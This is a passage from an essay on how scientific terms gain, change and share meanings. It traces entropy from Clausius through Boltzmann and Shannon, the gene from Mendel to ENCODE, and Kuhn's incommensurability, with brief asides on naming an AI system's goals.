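Clausius called these quantities "equivalence-values". They add up to zero over a complete cycle of a reversible engine. In any other cycle the sum is positive, and he called the excess an uncompensated transformation. His examples included conduction, friction and air rushing into an empty vessel. He could calculate all this in 1854, but he was still using the ratio to describe processes and did not yet treat it as measuring a property of a body.

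### The definition of 1865

Clausius, in *Concerning Several Conveniently Applicable Forms for the Main Equations* (1865), took that step. If the values *Q*/*T* always add up to zero when a body goes reversibly round a cycle and returns to its original condition, then they must be tracking changes in something that depends only on the body's condition. He called this quantity *S* and defined it by

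d*S* = d*Q*/*T*.

Here d*Q* is a very small amount of heat that the body absorbs in a reversible process, negative if the body gives off heat. *T* is the body's absolute temperature at that moment, and d*S* is the resulting small change in *S*. Adding up these changes gives the difference in *S* between two conditions. To give *S* a value for a single condition, Clausius had to choose a starting condition and measure from there.

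Dividing heat by the temperature *T* gives a total that does not depend on whether a gas is heated or expanded first. Suppose one mole of a simple gas such as helium (about 6 × 10²³ particles) goes from 300 to 400 kelvin (K), the unit of absolute temperature, while doubling its volume. The gas absorbs about 3,550 joules (J) of heat if it is heated and then expanded, but about 2,980 J if it is expanded and then heated. Dividing each small amount of heat by the temperature at which it enters gives a total of about 9.35 J/K either way.

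The definition also applies to conduction, even though conduction is not reversible. Suppose 1,200 J of heat passes directly from a body at 400 K to one at 300 K, and both bodies are so large that their temperatures hardly change. The hot body ends up in the same state as if it had given up the heat reversibly, so its *S* falls by 1,200/400 = 3 J/K. The *S* of the cold body rises by 1,200/300 = 4 J/K. The total rises by 1 J/K, which matches the equivalence-value from the 1854 formula. The table compares this with a perfect reversible engine that takes the same heat from the same hot body.

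| | Perfect engine | Direct conduction |
|---|---|---|
| Heat leaving the body at 400 K | 1,200 J | 1,200 J |
| Work done | 300 J | 0 J |
| Heat reaching the body at 300 K | 900 J | 1,200 J |
| Change in *S* of the hot body | −3 J/K | −3 J/K |
| Change in *S* of the cold body | +3 J/K | +4 J/K |
| Total change in *S* | 0 J/K | +1 J/K |

The engine column shows the pattern Clausius had found. The amount of heat differs between the two ends, but the ratio of heat to temperature is the same.

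### What heat, temperature and energy leave out

In the conduction example, something has changed permanently, because the heat could have done 300 J of work and can no longer do it between these two bodies. Yet the total energy is the same, the heat that left one body equals the heat that reached the other, and their temperatures have hardly changed.

With smaller bodies the temperatures would draw together, but not every change of this kind is a levelling of temperature. In Clausius's example, air rushes into an empty vessel. The air does no work on anything outside it, and its energy stays the same. For an ideal gas, the temperature at the end is also the same as at the start. Yet nobody can squeeze the air back into its old volume without turning some work into heat. Here the volume has changed, which plays no part in the conduction example. Entropy measures both changes on one scale.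 By a formula that Clausius gives for gases, a mole of ideal gas that doubles its volume in this way gains about 5.8 J/K in entropy.

So people had reason to want the concept of entropy whether or not they liked the word. Without it, they could list the kinds of process that never reverse themselves, but they could not add them together or say how much of one would make up for another.

### Why Clausius chose the word "entropy"

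Clausius first considered calling *S* the "transformation content" of a body, but he preferred to take names for important quantities from ancient languages so that every modern language could adopt them unchanged. He therefore made "entropy" from the Greek *tropē*, a transformation. He made the word resemble "energy" because he thought the two quantities were closely related in their physical meaning. He ended the paper with two laws: the energy of the universe is constant, and its entropy tends towards a maximum.

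Entropy was one of six quantities that Clausius listed in the same memoir. Another was "disgregation", which depended on how a body's particles were arranged, and he regarded entropy as the sum of disgregation and a second quantity that depended on the heat in the body. Physicists kept entropy and energy and dropped the other four. Clausius had defined and named all six with equal care, so his care does not explain which ones lasted. Entropy was the one that anybody could calculate from measured heat and temperature without first deciding how the particles were arranged. Clausius had his own picture of molecular motion before 1850, but he kept it out of his early memoirs. He explained in *On the nature of the motion which we call heat* (1857) that he wanted to separate conclusions that followed from general principles from those that depended on a particular kind of motion.

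### Tait and Maxwell give the word another meaning

Three years after Clausius published the word "entropy", Peter Guthrie Tait, an Edinburgh physicist who often worked with Thomson, used it to mean the availability of energy for work. Thomson had argued in 1852 that nature constantly dissipates energy, meaning that the energy remains but becomes less available, and Tait wanted a name for this availability. In a passage from his *Sketch of Thermodynamics* (1868) that Today in Science History reproduces, he calls "entropy" an excellent word but regrets that Clausius had applied it to "the negative of the idea we most naturally wish to express". He took the word over because he thought that inventing another would only confuse the student. Students who read both men would have learned from Clausius that the entropy of the universe tends towards a maximum, and from Tait that it "tends continually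 to zero".

James Clerk Maxwell, by then one of Britain's leading physicists, adopted Tait's usage in his textbook *Theory of Heat* (1871) and told readers that Clausius had used "entropy" for the part of a body's energy that cannot be turned into work. He had therefore both changed Clausius's usage and misreported it. Entropy is not a portion of energy, available or unavailable, and it has different units. In the conduction example, the entropy rises by 1 J/K whatever else is nearby, but the work lost depends on the coldest body within reach. The loss is 300 J if that body is at 300 K and 250 J if it is at 250 K, because an engine could still get some work out of the heat after it had reached 300 K.

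In 1873 the American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs published papers that used Clausius's entropy, together with energy and volume, to describe the condition of a body geometrically. Maxwell read them and saw his error. In a later edition of his book he returned to Clausius's definition and admitted that he had brought great confusion into the language of the subject. Tait replaced "entropy" with "available energy" in the second edition of his own book in 1877, so he now wrote that the available energy of the universe tended to zero. He mentioned Clausius's use of "entropy" but complained of a difficulty with its exact definition. He and Clausius were by then quarrelling openly over who deserved credit for the theory of heat, which probably made him less willing to accept Clausius's term.

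Maxwell was an excellent physicist with no wish to misreport Clausius, so national rivalry does not explain the whole episode. He had learned the word "entropy" largely from Tait's book. It seemed to make sense in the sentences he read, but a reader can follow many such sentences while attaching the wrong quantity to the word. The resemblance to "energy" that Clausius had wanted probably made it easier to think of entropy as a kind of energy. The equation allowed Maxwell to correct himself, because anyone could put numbers into it and find that Clausius and Tait were talking about different things. Someone who coined a word for an AI system's goal might have no equation, and would need another way for people using the word to discover that they meant different things by it.

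The mistake has lasted despite the equation. A page from the Linda Hall Library, a science library in the United States, still describes entropy as the name Clausius coined for unavailable energy.

### Boltzmann counts arrangements

In 1877 the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann related entropy to the number of ways in which the molecules of a body can be arranged. Max Planck later wrote the relation in its familiar form,

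*S* = *k* log *W*.

*W* is the number of detailed arrangements that look the same from outside. The logarithm is natural, and *k* is a constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K, that converts the count into the units Clausius used.

If we record only whether each of four molecules in a box is in the left or right half, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible arrangements. Only one has all four on the left. Four have three on the left and one on the right, since any of the four molecules could be the one on the right. Six have two on each side. If someone outside can see only how many molecules are in each half, then *W* is 1, 4 and 6 in these three cases, and the entropy is 0, 1.39*k* and 1.79*k*. If the molecules move at random, they will spend more time evenly divided than all on the left, because there are more ways to be evenly divided. With 100 molecules there is still only one arrangement with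 all of them on the left, but about 10²⁹ with fifty on each side.

The formula uses a logarithm because combining two systems multiplies their numbers of arrangements but adds their entropies. Two such boxes, each evenly divided, have 6 × 6 = 36 arrangements together, and log 36 is twice log 6.

Boltzmann's formula agrees with Clausius's where both apply. When a mole of ideal gas doubles its volume, each molecule has twice as many places to be, so *W* doubles once for every molecule. The entropy therefore rises by *k* × 6.02 × 10²³ × log 2, or 5.8 J/K, the same figure Clausius's formula gives from heat and temperature alone.

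This agreement is the best reason to say that Boltzmann extended the concept. Physicists could keep every entropy value they had already measured, and they could now also assign an entropy to a gas that had not reached equilibrium, which Clausius's definition handled badly. But they had to give up Clausius's claim that an uncompensated passage of heat from cold to hot can never occur. If entropy depends on counting arrangements, such events are very unlikely rather than impossible, and in small systems they happen often. The four molecules will all be on the left about one-sixteenth of the time. Tait was already arguing against Clausius in 1877 that small exceptions to the law occur in every mass of gas.

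The concept survived, but the strict law that Clausius had attached to it did not. Whether to call this an extension or a replacement depends partly on whether the strict law is taken to be part of the meaning of "entropy". Feyerabend thought it was, and argued from Brownian motion that the two entropies are incommensurable. But their values match, which is a reason not to call the change a simple replacement, since nothing similar happened when chemists gave up phlogiston.

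Popular accounts often read the later idea of entropy as disorder back into Clausius's work. EBSCO's *Clausius and the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, for example, explains the word he coined as describing increasing disorder, but his 1865 definition uses only heat and temperature. His concept of disgregation came closer to the later idea, but he had no way of counting molecular arrangements.

### Shannon borrows the word

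In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. He needed a measure of how uncertain a receiver is about the next message before it arrives. If the possible messages have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, his measure is

*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …).

Shannon called the quantity *H* entropy. With logarithms to base 2, it is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A loaded coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because its results are easier to guess, and a coin with two heads has none.

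The formula is closely related to Boltzmann's. If there are *W* equally likely messages, *H* is log *W*. For the six evenly divided arrangements of four molecules, *H* is 2.58 bits, and changing to natural logarithms and multiplying by *k* gives 1.79*k*, as before. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that the formulas match because the entropy of a gas is Shannon's measure applied to what an observer does not know about the molecules, which would make Shannon's concept the more general one.

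Jaynes has a good case about the mathematics, but people draw different conclusions from the two quantities. Someone who knows how much the entropy of a boiler and its surroundings has risen can calculate how much work has been lost, and can be sure for all practical purposes that the total will not fall again. The entropy of English prose does not rise towards a maximum, and a fair coin's high entropy does not mean that work has been lost. Shannon proved instead that *H* limits how short coded messages can be on average if the receiver is to recover the originals exactly. Engineers also went on measuring the entropy of steam as they had before 1948. So Shannon extended a formula to a new subject and created a second concept there, without replacing the first. The shared name probably does little harm, as long as people check that a conclusion about one concept holds for the other before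 applying it there.

### Did von Neumann suggest the name?

According to a popular story, Shannon took the word "entropy" from the mathematician John von Neumann. The usual source is Tribus and McIrvine's *Energy and Information* (1971), which reports that Tribus asked Shannon about the name in 1961. Shannon replied that he had thought of "information" and then of "uncertainty". Von Neumann recommended "entropy" instead, because statistical mechanics already used the same function under that name. He added that Shannon would always have the advantage in a debate, since nobody knows what entropy really is.

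When the engineer Robert Price asked Shannon about the story in a taped conversation (Shannon and Price, 1984), Shannon said that he did not think von Neumann had suggested the word, and then that he was quite sure the exchange had not happened. Price pointed out that "entropy" already appears in Shannon's confidential 1945 report on cryptography, with a comparison to statistical mechanics. Price also believed that Shannon and von Neumann had not been in contact at that time.

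The 1945 report is good evidence that Shannon had the word three years before his famous paper, but weaker evidence that von Neumann didn't suggest it. Shannon told the editors that he first obtained results with the formula in 1940–41 at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann was a professor, so they could have talked about it then. The remaining evidence is Shannon's own denial, on tape, and another man's account of what Shannon had told him, printed ten years after the conversation. The denial is the better evidence, though Shannon was recalling events some forty years old. The joke was out of date in any case, because by the 1940s physicists had agreed for decades on how to calculate the entropy of a gas. The first reason in the story, that the formula already had a name, would have been enough.

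## How could biologists use the word "gene" before they knew what genes were?

Biologists had the word "gene" from 1909 and used it productively for decades before they could say what a gene is made of. They could do this because "gene" was a placeholder term, a word for whatever plays a certain role, introduced before anyone knows what that thing is. The gene's role was to explain a pattern in how offspring resemble their parents. Entropy was named in the opposite order, since Clausius could calculate it before he had a word for it.

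### Mendel's elements and de Vries's pangens

Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brno, reported the pattern in 1866 after years of crossing garden peas. He called a visible feature, such as round or wrinkled seeds, a *Merkmal* ("character"). *Mendel's terminology and notation reveal his understanding of genetics* explains that he began with plants that bred true, meaning that when they fertilised themselves, their offspring had the same features. When he crossed round-seeded plants with wrinkled-seeded ones, all the hybrid seeds were round. When the hybrids fertilised themselves, the wrinkled form came back. He counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio close to three to one.

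In modern terms, each plant has two factors for seed shape, one from each parent, and passes on one of them at random. If *A* makes seeds round and *a* leaves them wrinkled, a hybrid is *Aa*. Its offspring are equally likely to be *AA*, *Aa*, *aA* or *aa*, and only *aa* seeds are wrinkled. Mendel wrote about "elements" in the egg and pollen cells but said very little about what they were.

Other biologists proposed detailed theories of what carried heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that cells all over the body shed tiny "gemmules", which collect in the sexual organs. Hugo de Vries, a Dutch botanist, revised this theory in 1889. According to *100 years of the theory of the gene*, his "pangens" moved from the nucleus to the rest of the cell, and passed from a cell only to its daughter cells. August Weismann, a German zoologist, thought that particles in the egg corresponded to separate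 parts of the body. Nobody had observed any of these particles. So when de Vries and others drew attention to Mendel's results in 1900, biologists had a clear numerical pattern to explain and several names for its cause, most of them tied to a particular theory.

### Johannsen's beans

Wilhelm Johannsen was a Danish plant physiologist who became a professor in Copenhagen without a university degree (*William Johannsen and the Genotype Concept*). He wanted to know what happens when a breeder keeps breeding from the largest or smallest individuals. He used beans, which normally fertilise themselves, and kept the descendants of each original plant apart. He called each family a pure line. He had nineteen of them and published his first results in 1903.

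Beans in the heaviest line averaged about 0.64 g and those in the lightest about 0.35 g. Weights also varied a lot within each line, so Johannsen planted light and heavy beans from the same line separately and weighed their offspring. He repeated this for six years. In the last year, the light beans from one of the heavy lines averaged 0.56 g and the heavy ones 0.81 g. The offspring of the light beans averaged 0.69 g and those of the heavy beans 0.68 g, so six years of selection within the line had no effect on their weight.

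Self-fertilisation explains why. When an *Aa* plant fertilises itself, only half its offspring are *Aa*, and the rest are *AA* or *aa*, which breed true. The share of *Aa* plants halves with each generation and falls below 1% after seven. Beans in an old line therefore inherit practically the same factors, and they differ in weight because of soil, weather or their place in the pod. *Digitalizing breeding in plants* makes the general point that selection can remove variation but cannot create it. A breeder who picks the heaviest beans from a mixed sack will get heavier beans in the next crop, because more of those picked come from heavy lines, but the gains stop once only the heaviest line is left.

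A bean that weighs 0.5 g could be a small bean from a heavy line or a large bean from a light one, and the way to find out is to plant it and weigh its descendants. Johannsen called what an observer can measure the phenotype, and the inherited constitution behind it the genotype. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Wilhelm Johannsen's Genotype-Phenotype Distinction* traces both terms to his bean experiments. He introduced them in a 1909 textbook and developed them in a 1911 paper.

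### A word meant to be free of hypotheses

"Gene" appeared in the same textbook. Johannsen called the word "completely free from any hypothesis" (quoted in *Queer Genes*, in a translation by Evelyn Fox Keller, a historian and philosopher of biology). He meant it to express only the evident fact that something in the egg and sperm specifies many of an organism's characteristics. He made the word by shortening "pangen", but fourteen years later, in *Some Remarks About Units in Heredity*, he insisted that his terms had nothing at all to do with de Vries's pangens. This conflicts with the word's origin less than it seems to, because he had kept a syllable of "pangen" but rejected the theory behind it.

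Johannsen had a practical reason for wanting a word that assumed nothing about what genes were. Early Mendelians spoke of "unit-characters", as if each unit in the egg produced one visible feature of the adult. Experiments soon produced results that didn't fit this picture. In Johannsen's simplified account of one case, in garden stocks, three factors *A*, *B* and *C* each have no visible effect alone. *A* and *B* together give coloured flowers, and all three together give colour and hairy leaves. So none of the three is the factor for colour. Johannsen wanted geneticists to stop saying "unit-character" because "words too often govern thoughts".

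Johannsen's word was not as free of hypotheses as he claimed. The 1909 passage goes on to say that the determiners are present in "separate, and thereby independent ways". This hypothesis was partly wrong, since Thomas Hunt Morgan's group in New York soon found many factors that tend to be inherited together. Johannsen conceded in 1923 that an old-fashioned way of thinking about bodily parts had somewhat influenced him when he coined the term. *We still fail to account for Mendel's observations* credits him with first defining the gene as the determinant of a trait. By 1923 he would have disliked that description, because he had come to think that the whole genotype produces each trait by reacting with its surroundings, and that single genes are "powerless".

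Johannsen used "gene" to refer to a hereditary difference rather than a trait, because breeding experiments reveal only differences. A ratio of 3 : 1 indicates that two parents differ at one point in their hereditary constitution, and a ratio of 9 : 3 : 3 : 1 indicates that they differ at two. He suspected that much of the genotype could not be divided into genes, because Morgan's flies were still flies however many defective genes they had. Roll-Hansen (2014), in *The holist tradition in twentieth century genetics*, argues that critics later drew on this view of the genotype as a whole to attack theories that explained everything by separate genes.

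Biologists who disagreed about what genes were could still use the same word because of the ratios. One who thought genes were particles and another who thought they were chemical conditions could make the same cross, count the same offspring and agree on how many genes were involved. A placeholder for an AI system's unknown goal would need a comparable procedure that people with different theories could use to determine when the word applies.

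### Sturtevant puts genes in order

By 1911, Morgan's group had found several fruit fly mutations whose factors were often inherited together, including white eyes, vermilion (bright red) eyes and miniature wings. Morgan proposed that these factors lie on the same chromosome, one of the threadlike bodies in the cell nucleus. Chromosomes come in pairs, and the members of a pair sometimes exchange segments when an egg forms, which is called crossing over. If an exchange can happen anywhere along the chromosome, it will separate two distant factors more often than two close ones.

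Alfred Sturtevant, an undergraduate in the laboratory, realized he could turn this into a map. He drew the first version overnight and, according to Caltech's *The First Genetic-Linkage Map*, showed it to Morgan the next morning. He published it in 1913.

Sturtevant worked from counts of flies. ROTEL's *Calculating map distances with a dihybrid testcross* describes a cross from his paper in which each mother had one chromosome with the factors for white eyes and miniature wings, and another with the factors for red eyes and long wings. The fathers had white eyes and miniature wings. Of the offspring, 225 had white eyes with long wings and 247 had red eyes with miniature wings. These 472 flies were recombinants, because they combined factors from both of their mother's chromosomes. Dividing the number of recombinants by the total number of offspring gives the percentage of crossing over. Sturtevant's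 pooled results for three genes were as follows.

| Pair of genes | Recombinants | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| White and vermilion | 471 of 1,584 | 29.7 |
| Vermilion and miniature | 17 of 573 | 3.0 |
| White and miniature | 2,062 of 6,116 | 33.7 |

Sturtevant treated one per cent of crossing over as one unit of distance. If the genes lie in a line, the two shorter distances should add up to the longest. With vermilion in the middle, white and miniature should be 29.7 + 3.0 = 32.7 units apart, close to the measured 33.7. The other two orders fit much worse. With miniature in the middle, white and vermilion should be 33.7 + 3.0 = 36.7 units apart, but the measured distance is 29.7. With white in the middle, vermilion and miniature should be 29.7 + 33.7 = 63.4 units apart, but the measured distance is 3.0.

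Over longer distances, the sums no longer matched the measurements. The gene for rudimentary wings is 26.9 units from vermilion, on the side away from white, so it should be 56.6 units from white, but the measured distance was 45.2. Sturtevant proposed that two exchanges can occur between distant genes, and that the second restores the original combination, so the count misses both. A breeder can check this with a third gene between the other two. After a double exchange, the outer genes are still together but the middle one has changed places. Sturtevant therefore calculated long distances by adding short ones, as geneticists still do. His unit is now called the centimorgan.

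He concluded that the factors lie in a linear series, "at least mathematically". The qualification was fair, since he could not learn what lay at any point on the map by sorting flies by their eyes and wings. But "gene" now meant more than it had in 1909. A gene had a position relative to other genes, and biologists could assign a new mutation a position that other laboratories could check.

Geneticists worked without an answer for another generation. In his Nobel lecture, *The Relation of Genetics to Physiology and Medicine*, Morgan (1934) said that geneticists did not agree on whether genes were real or purely fictitious. He added that this made no difference to their experiments, because they could locate the unit on its chromosome either way. In 1923, Johannsen had accepted that Mendelian factors were in or on the chromosomes, but he preferred to think of them as local chemical conditions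 and wondered whether they were anything more than departures from a chromosome's normal state.

Morgan was right about the breeding experiments of his time, but other experiments could address the question they left open. In 1927 Morgan's former student Hermann Muller showed that X-rays cause mutations, which suggested that genes were physical things that radiation could damage. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues changed the inherited type of a bacterium by giving it purified DNA from another. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA, a long double chain of four kinds of chemical letter, each paired with a partner on the opposite chain. Biologists now seemed able to define a gene as a stretch of DNA.

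### Benzer takes the gene apart

According to the geneticist Portin, biologists from the 1910s to the 1930s mostly saw the gene as the smallest unit of recombination, mutation, function and transmission from parent to offspring. They thought that crossing over happened between genes and never inside them, that a mutation changed a whole gene, and that a whole gene did one job. They had not needed to ask which of these four roles made something a gene, because all four seemed to pick out the same unit.

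Seymour Benzer, an American physicist who had turned to biology, separated them in the 1950s. He used T4, a virus that infects bacteria, and mutations in a region of its DNA called rII. Viruses with these mutations can multiply in one strain of bacterium, B, but not in another, K. Benzer infected strain B with two different mutants, so that their DNA could recombine, and spread the offspring on strain K. Only viruses whose DNA had recombined to form an undamaged rII region could grow there, so he could find a single recombinant among a million viruses, whereas Sturtevant had had to look at flies one by one.

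Benzer found that recombination happens inside a gene, between sites very close together on the DNA. *On the Topology of the Genetic Fine Structure* (Benzer, 1959) examines how these sites are arranged, and its results fit a simple line with no branches. The linear order that Sturtevant had described for genes, "at least mathematically," also held within a gene, almost down to the single letter of DNA.

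To find units of function, Benzer infected strain K with two mutants at once. If their damage is in different functional units, each mutant can supply what the other lacks and both multiply, which can't happen if the damage is in the same unit. Harvard's *Benzer Phage System* explains that the mutations fell into two groups side by side, A and B. Two mutants could grow together only if they came from different groups. So rII contained two functional units, each with a great many places where mutation could occur.

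Benzer proposed a separate word for each unit. A cistron is a unit of function, named after the "cis-trans" test, which compares two mutations on the same chromosome with two on different ones. A muton is the smallest stretch that can mutate, and a recon is the smallest that recombination can exchange. In DNA, the muton and the recon both turned out to be about one pair of letters, which biologists already had a name for, and they stopped using both words. "Cistron" lasted longer. LibreTexts' *Fundamental Properties of Genes* still defines it as a gene identified by this test, and biologists call a messenger molecule "polycistronic" if it carries instructions for several proteins. In most other contexts, they kept saying "gene" and usually meant the cistron.

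### Split genes, overlapping genes and ENCODE

By the 1960s the cistron had a simple molecular interpretation. A gene was a continuous stretch of DNA that a cell copies into RNA, a related molecule, which it then uses to build one protein. Biologists soon found exceptions to almost every part of this definition.

In 1976 members of Frederick Sanger's laboratory in Cambridge found that a small virus, φX174, has one gene entirely inside another. Cells read the letters of a gene three at a time. If they start one letter later, they get a different series of triplets and build a different protein. The same DNA therefore belongs to two genes, and one mutation can damage both.

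A year later, teams led by Phillip Sharp and Richard Roberts found that many genes are split. To make a protein from a split gene, the cell copies a long stretch of DNA into RNA, cuts out sections called introns, and joins the remaining sections, called exons. It can often join the exons in more than one way. One fruit-fly gene, *Dscam*, has alternative exons that could in principle produce 38,016 different proteins. Biologists still count *Dscam* as one gene, so the rule "one gene, one protein" doesn't fit it.

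In 2007 the ENCODE project, a large effort to catalogue the working parts of the human genome, published a close study of one per cent of it. The researchers found that cells copy far more of the DNA into RNA than anyone had expected, and that many of the copies overlap or include pieces from distant places. In response, Mark Gerstein and several colleagues proposed that a gene is the combined set of DNA sequences that encode a coherent group of products, which may overlap. To apply this definition, a biologist counts stretches of DNA that code for finished proteins as one gene if they overlap, then does the same separately for finished RNA products. The *Dscam* proteins therefore come from one gene, and introns and most control sequences belong to no gene. The rule leaves little to individual judgement, but it merges the two overlapping genes of φX174 because their proteins share DNA. Biologists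 had counted these genes separately because they encode different proteins, with cells reading the shared DNA differently for each.

Most biologists did not adopt it. When the difference matters, they name the specific thing they mean, such as an exon, a transcript (one RNA copy), a coding sequence or a locus (a place on a chromosome). Databases give each human gene an approved symbol and list its products underneath. The committee that approves the symbols has used a deliberately loose definition, a segment of DNA that contributes to an organism's features or function, and it accepts indirect evidence where nobody has shown what a segment does. Apart from specifying DNA, this is fairly close to Johannsen's policy.

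### Is there one gene concept?

Philosophers disagree about whether all the biologists who have used the word "gene" share a concept. Kitcher argued that "dephlogisticated air" referred to different things on different occasions, and in 1982 he applied the same idea to "gene". Biologists have identified genes by inherited differences, by Benzer's test and by molecular products, and these methods pick out different segments of DNA. What a speaker refers to depends on which method they are relying on at the time. Kitcher later wrote that a gene is anything a competent biologist has chosen to call one. He thought this harmless, because biologists can describe the DNA itself as precisely as they like.

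In the 1990s Kenneth Waters argued that molecular biologists do have a single concept of the gene, with blanks to fill in. On his account, a gene is always a gene *for* the sequence of some particular product, made at some stage in some type of cell. Introns, for example, belong to the gene for the first RNA copy but not to the gene for the finished protein. Biologists who seem to disagree may just have filled in the blanks differently. Waters's account also explains why they rarely confuse one another, since the context usually shows which product they mean.

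Paul Griffiths and Karola Stotz reply that biologists use "gene" for at least three things. One is the factor that explains a pattern of inheritance, much as it was for Mendel and Morgan. Another is a stretch of DNA that databases list as a gene because it looks like the textbook examples. The third is whatever collection of DNA sequences is used to make a given product, even if a cell assembles it from scattered pieces. In a survey reported in 2004, they and Rob Knight showed biologists unusual cases and asked how many genes each contained. The answers varied, partly with the respondent's field. This is some evidence against a single concept, although Waters could reply that asking how many genes there are without specifying a product leaves his blanks empty.

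A rare inherited condition that gives people extra fingers is harder to fit to any single definition of "gene." In some families, the cause is a change in a short control sequence that helps switch on a gene called *SHH*. The sequence is about a million letters away from *SHH*, inside an intron of an unrelated gene. Someone tracing the condition through a family by Sturtevant's method would locate a "gene for extra fingers" at the control sequence. A molecular biologist would say the control sequence is not a gene because it does not encode a protein.

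Both would be right in their own sense of the word. Waters can accept this, because he claims only that the molecular concept is unified and treats the classical one separately. So everyone in the dispute allows for at least two concepts. They disagree about whether the molecular one divides further, which depends largely on whether a concept with blanks counts as one concept or many. The case for separating the classical concept from the molecular one is much stronger, because someone who confused them would look for a faulty protein in the wrong gene.

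In *The Century of the Gene* (2000), Keller went further and suggested that biologists might need new words. She also saw that they had managed without them because a loose term let people in different fields work on the same problems before they agreed on what the problems were about. Biologists have since added many precise terms for parts and products of genes, but none has replaced "gene".

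## What did Kuhn and Feyerabend claim, and can people understand concepts they do not share?

Biologists who mean different things by "gene" can ask one another to explain, but a historian cannot ask an author who died more than two thousand years ago. In the late 1940s Thomas Kuhn, then a graduate student in physics at Harvard, was reading Aristotle's physics and kept finding passages that looked like nonsense, such as those that seemed to say that a vacuum is impossible and that force is proportional to motion. Kuhn could not believe that someone so able had written such things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, the text suddenly made sense to him once he read some of its central words with different meanings.

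One of these words was "motion", the usual translation of Aristotle's *kinesis*. A modern physicist uses it for change of place. Aristotle used it for many kinds of change, such as an acorn growing into an oak or a sick person recovering, and treated change of place as a special case. In this sense, a falling stone is like a recovering patient, because both pass from one condition to another and stop when they reach the new one. Newton instead treated steady motion in a straight line as a condition that a body stays in until something disturbs it. A reader who brings Newton's idea to Aristotle will think Aristotle got simple facts wrong, when often he was grouping the facts differently.

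Kuhn gave up theoretical physics to study breaks of this kind. In 1962 he described theories on either side of such a break as incommensurable, a term from geometry that means "having no common measure". Paul Feyerabend, his colleague at Berkeley, used the same word in a long paper published that year. The two had discussed a draft of Kuhn's book, but they meant slightly different things by the word.

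### Kuhn's thesis of 1962

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn used "paradigm" for an achievement that scientists take as a model for further work, and also for the set of theories, methods and standards that goes with it. In a revolution, scientists replace one paradigm with another. Kuhn argued that supporters of rival paradigms always talk at least slightly at cross-purposes, because they differ over problems, standards, concepts, and even what they see.

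Newton's theory of gravity shows how problems and standards can change. Many people at first rejected it because it did not explain why bodies attract each other, which followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected any theory of mechanics to do. Once physicists accepted the theory, they stopped treating this as a proper scientific question, until general relativity offered an answer. Scientists can also lose explanations they once had, which philosophers call "Kuhn-loss". For example, phlogiston was supposed to explain why metals resemble one another, but Lavoisier's chemistry did not explain this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* notes that Kuhn expected a new theory to keep nearly all of the old one's success with quantitative problems, so the explanations lost are mostly looser ones like this.

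Scientists also keep old words and change what they apply them to. Chemists counted alloys as compounds before John Dalton's atomic theory and as mixtures afterwards. A sentence such as "brass is a compound" therefore went from true to false, though no one had learned anything new about brass in particular.

Kuhn's most controversial claim was that people with different paradigms see different things. When a stone swings on a string, a follower of Aristotle sees it falling with difficulty, while a follower of Newton sees a pendulum. Kuhn wrote that supporters of competing paradigms work in different worlds, "in a sense that I am unable to explicate further", but also that the world does not change with the paradigm. Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, finds that Kuhn's book never clearly resolves this tension. He suggests a more modest reading, in which the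 "world" of a theory is just the set of things its terms are supposed to refer to.

### Why one new word does not help

Kuhn spent the next thirty years narrowing his thesis. By 1983 he was claiming only that a small group of terms, usually defined through one another, cannot be translated from one theory into the other. Scientists on both sides use most of their words in the same way. He said this was what he had meant all along about language, though Sankey thinks it was far from obvious in 1962.

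Kuhn still had to explain why these few terms resist translation. A change of meaning is not enough to explain it because, as Sankey points out, two words could swap meanings and anyone who knew about the swap could translate perfectly. The lack of a single word for something does not explain it either, since a phrase will often do, as "mother's brother" does in English.

Kuhn's answer was the no-overlap principle, under which two kind terms cannot share members unless one kind contains the other. The principle allows "dog" and "mammal", because every dog is a mammal, and "dog" and "cat", because nothing is both. Read literally, it is too strong. It would rule out using "male" and "horse" together, since only some horses are male and some males are cows, yet these terms cause no trouble. The principle makes better sense as a rule about terms that people learn together as alternatives, such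 as "solid", "liquid" and "gas".

The word "planet" broke the rule when astronomers moved from Ptolemy's earth-centred system to Copernicus's sun-centred one.

| Body | Ptolemy's system | Copernican system |
|---|---|---|
| Mars | Planet | Planet |
| Sun | Planet | Star |
| Moon | Planet | Satellite of the earth |
| Earth | Not a planet | Planet |

Suppose a follower of Ptolemy tries to take in the new idea by adding one word, "c-planet", for whatever Copernicans call a planet. Mars is now both a planet and a c-planet. The sun is only a planet, and the earth is only a c-planet, so neither kind contains the other. This overlap causes trouble because each word comes with a law. Planets go round the earth, and c-planets go round the sun, so the astronomer now has two conflicting expectations about Mars. To remove the conflict, they must stop inferring that anything called a planet goes round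 the earth. But that inference was much of the reason for having the word "planet", which now only lists seven bodies that move against the background of the stars.

Adding a word is often harmless. When European chemists learned of platinum in the eighteenth century, they could add it to the list of metals without disturbing gold or silver. The principle gives a rough test for whether a new kind can be added this way. The first step is to ask whether it fits inside or beside the existing kinds, or cuts across them. If it cuts across them, the second is to ask whether the laws attached to the old and new kinds give conflicting predictions about the things they share. A new term for an AI system's goal might pass this test easily. It would fail if, for example, it covered some of the behaviour people now call deceptive and some they call honest, and supported predictions about that behaviour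 that conflicted with those the existing terms support.

Kuhn analysed "phlogiston" in the same way. Chemists learned the word together with "principle" and "element" in their old senses. Modern phrases can replace "phlogiston" in some places but not everywhere, and Kuhn concluded that a reader has to learn the three words together.

He later extended the idea to neighbouring contemporary fields. He compared the growth of science to the branching of species, in which incommensurable vocabularies help keep specialities apart. The classical and molecular senses of "gene" seem to be a mild case, since biologists manage by keeping track of which sense is in use.

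### Feyerabend's narrower thesis

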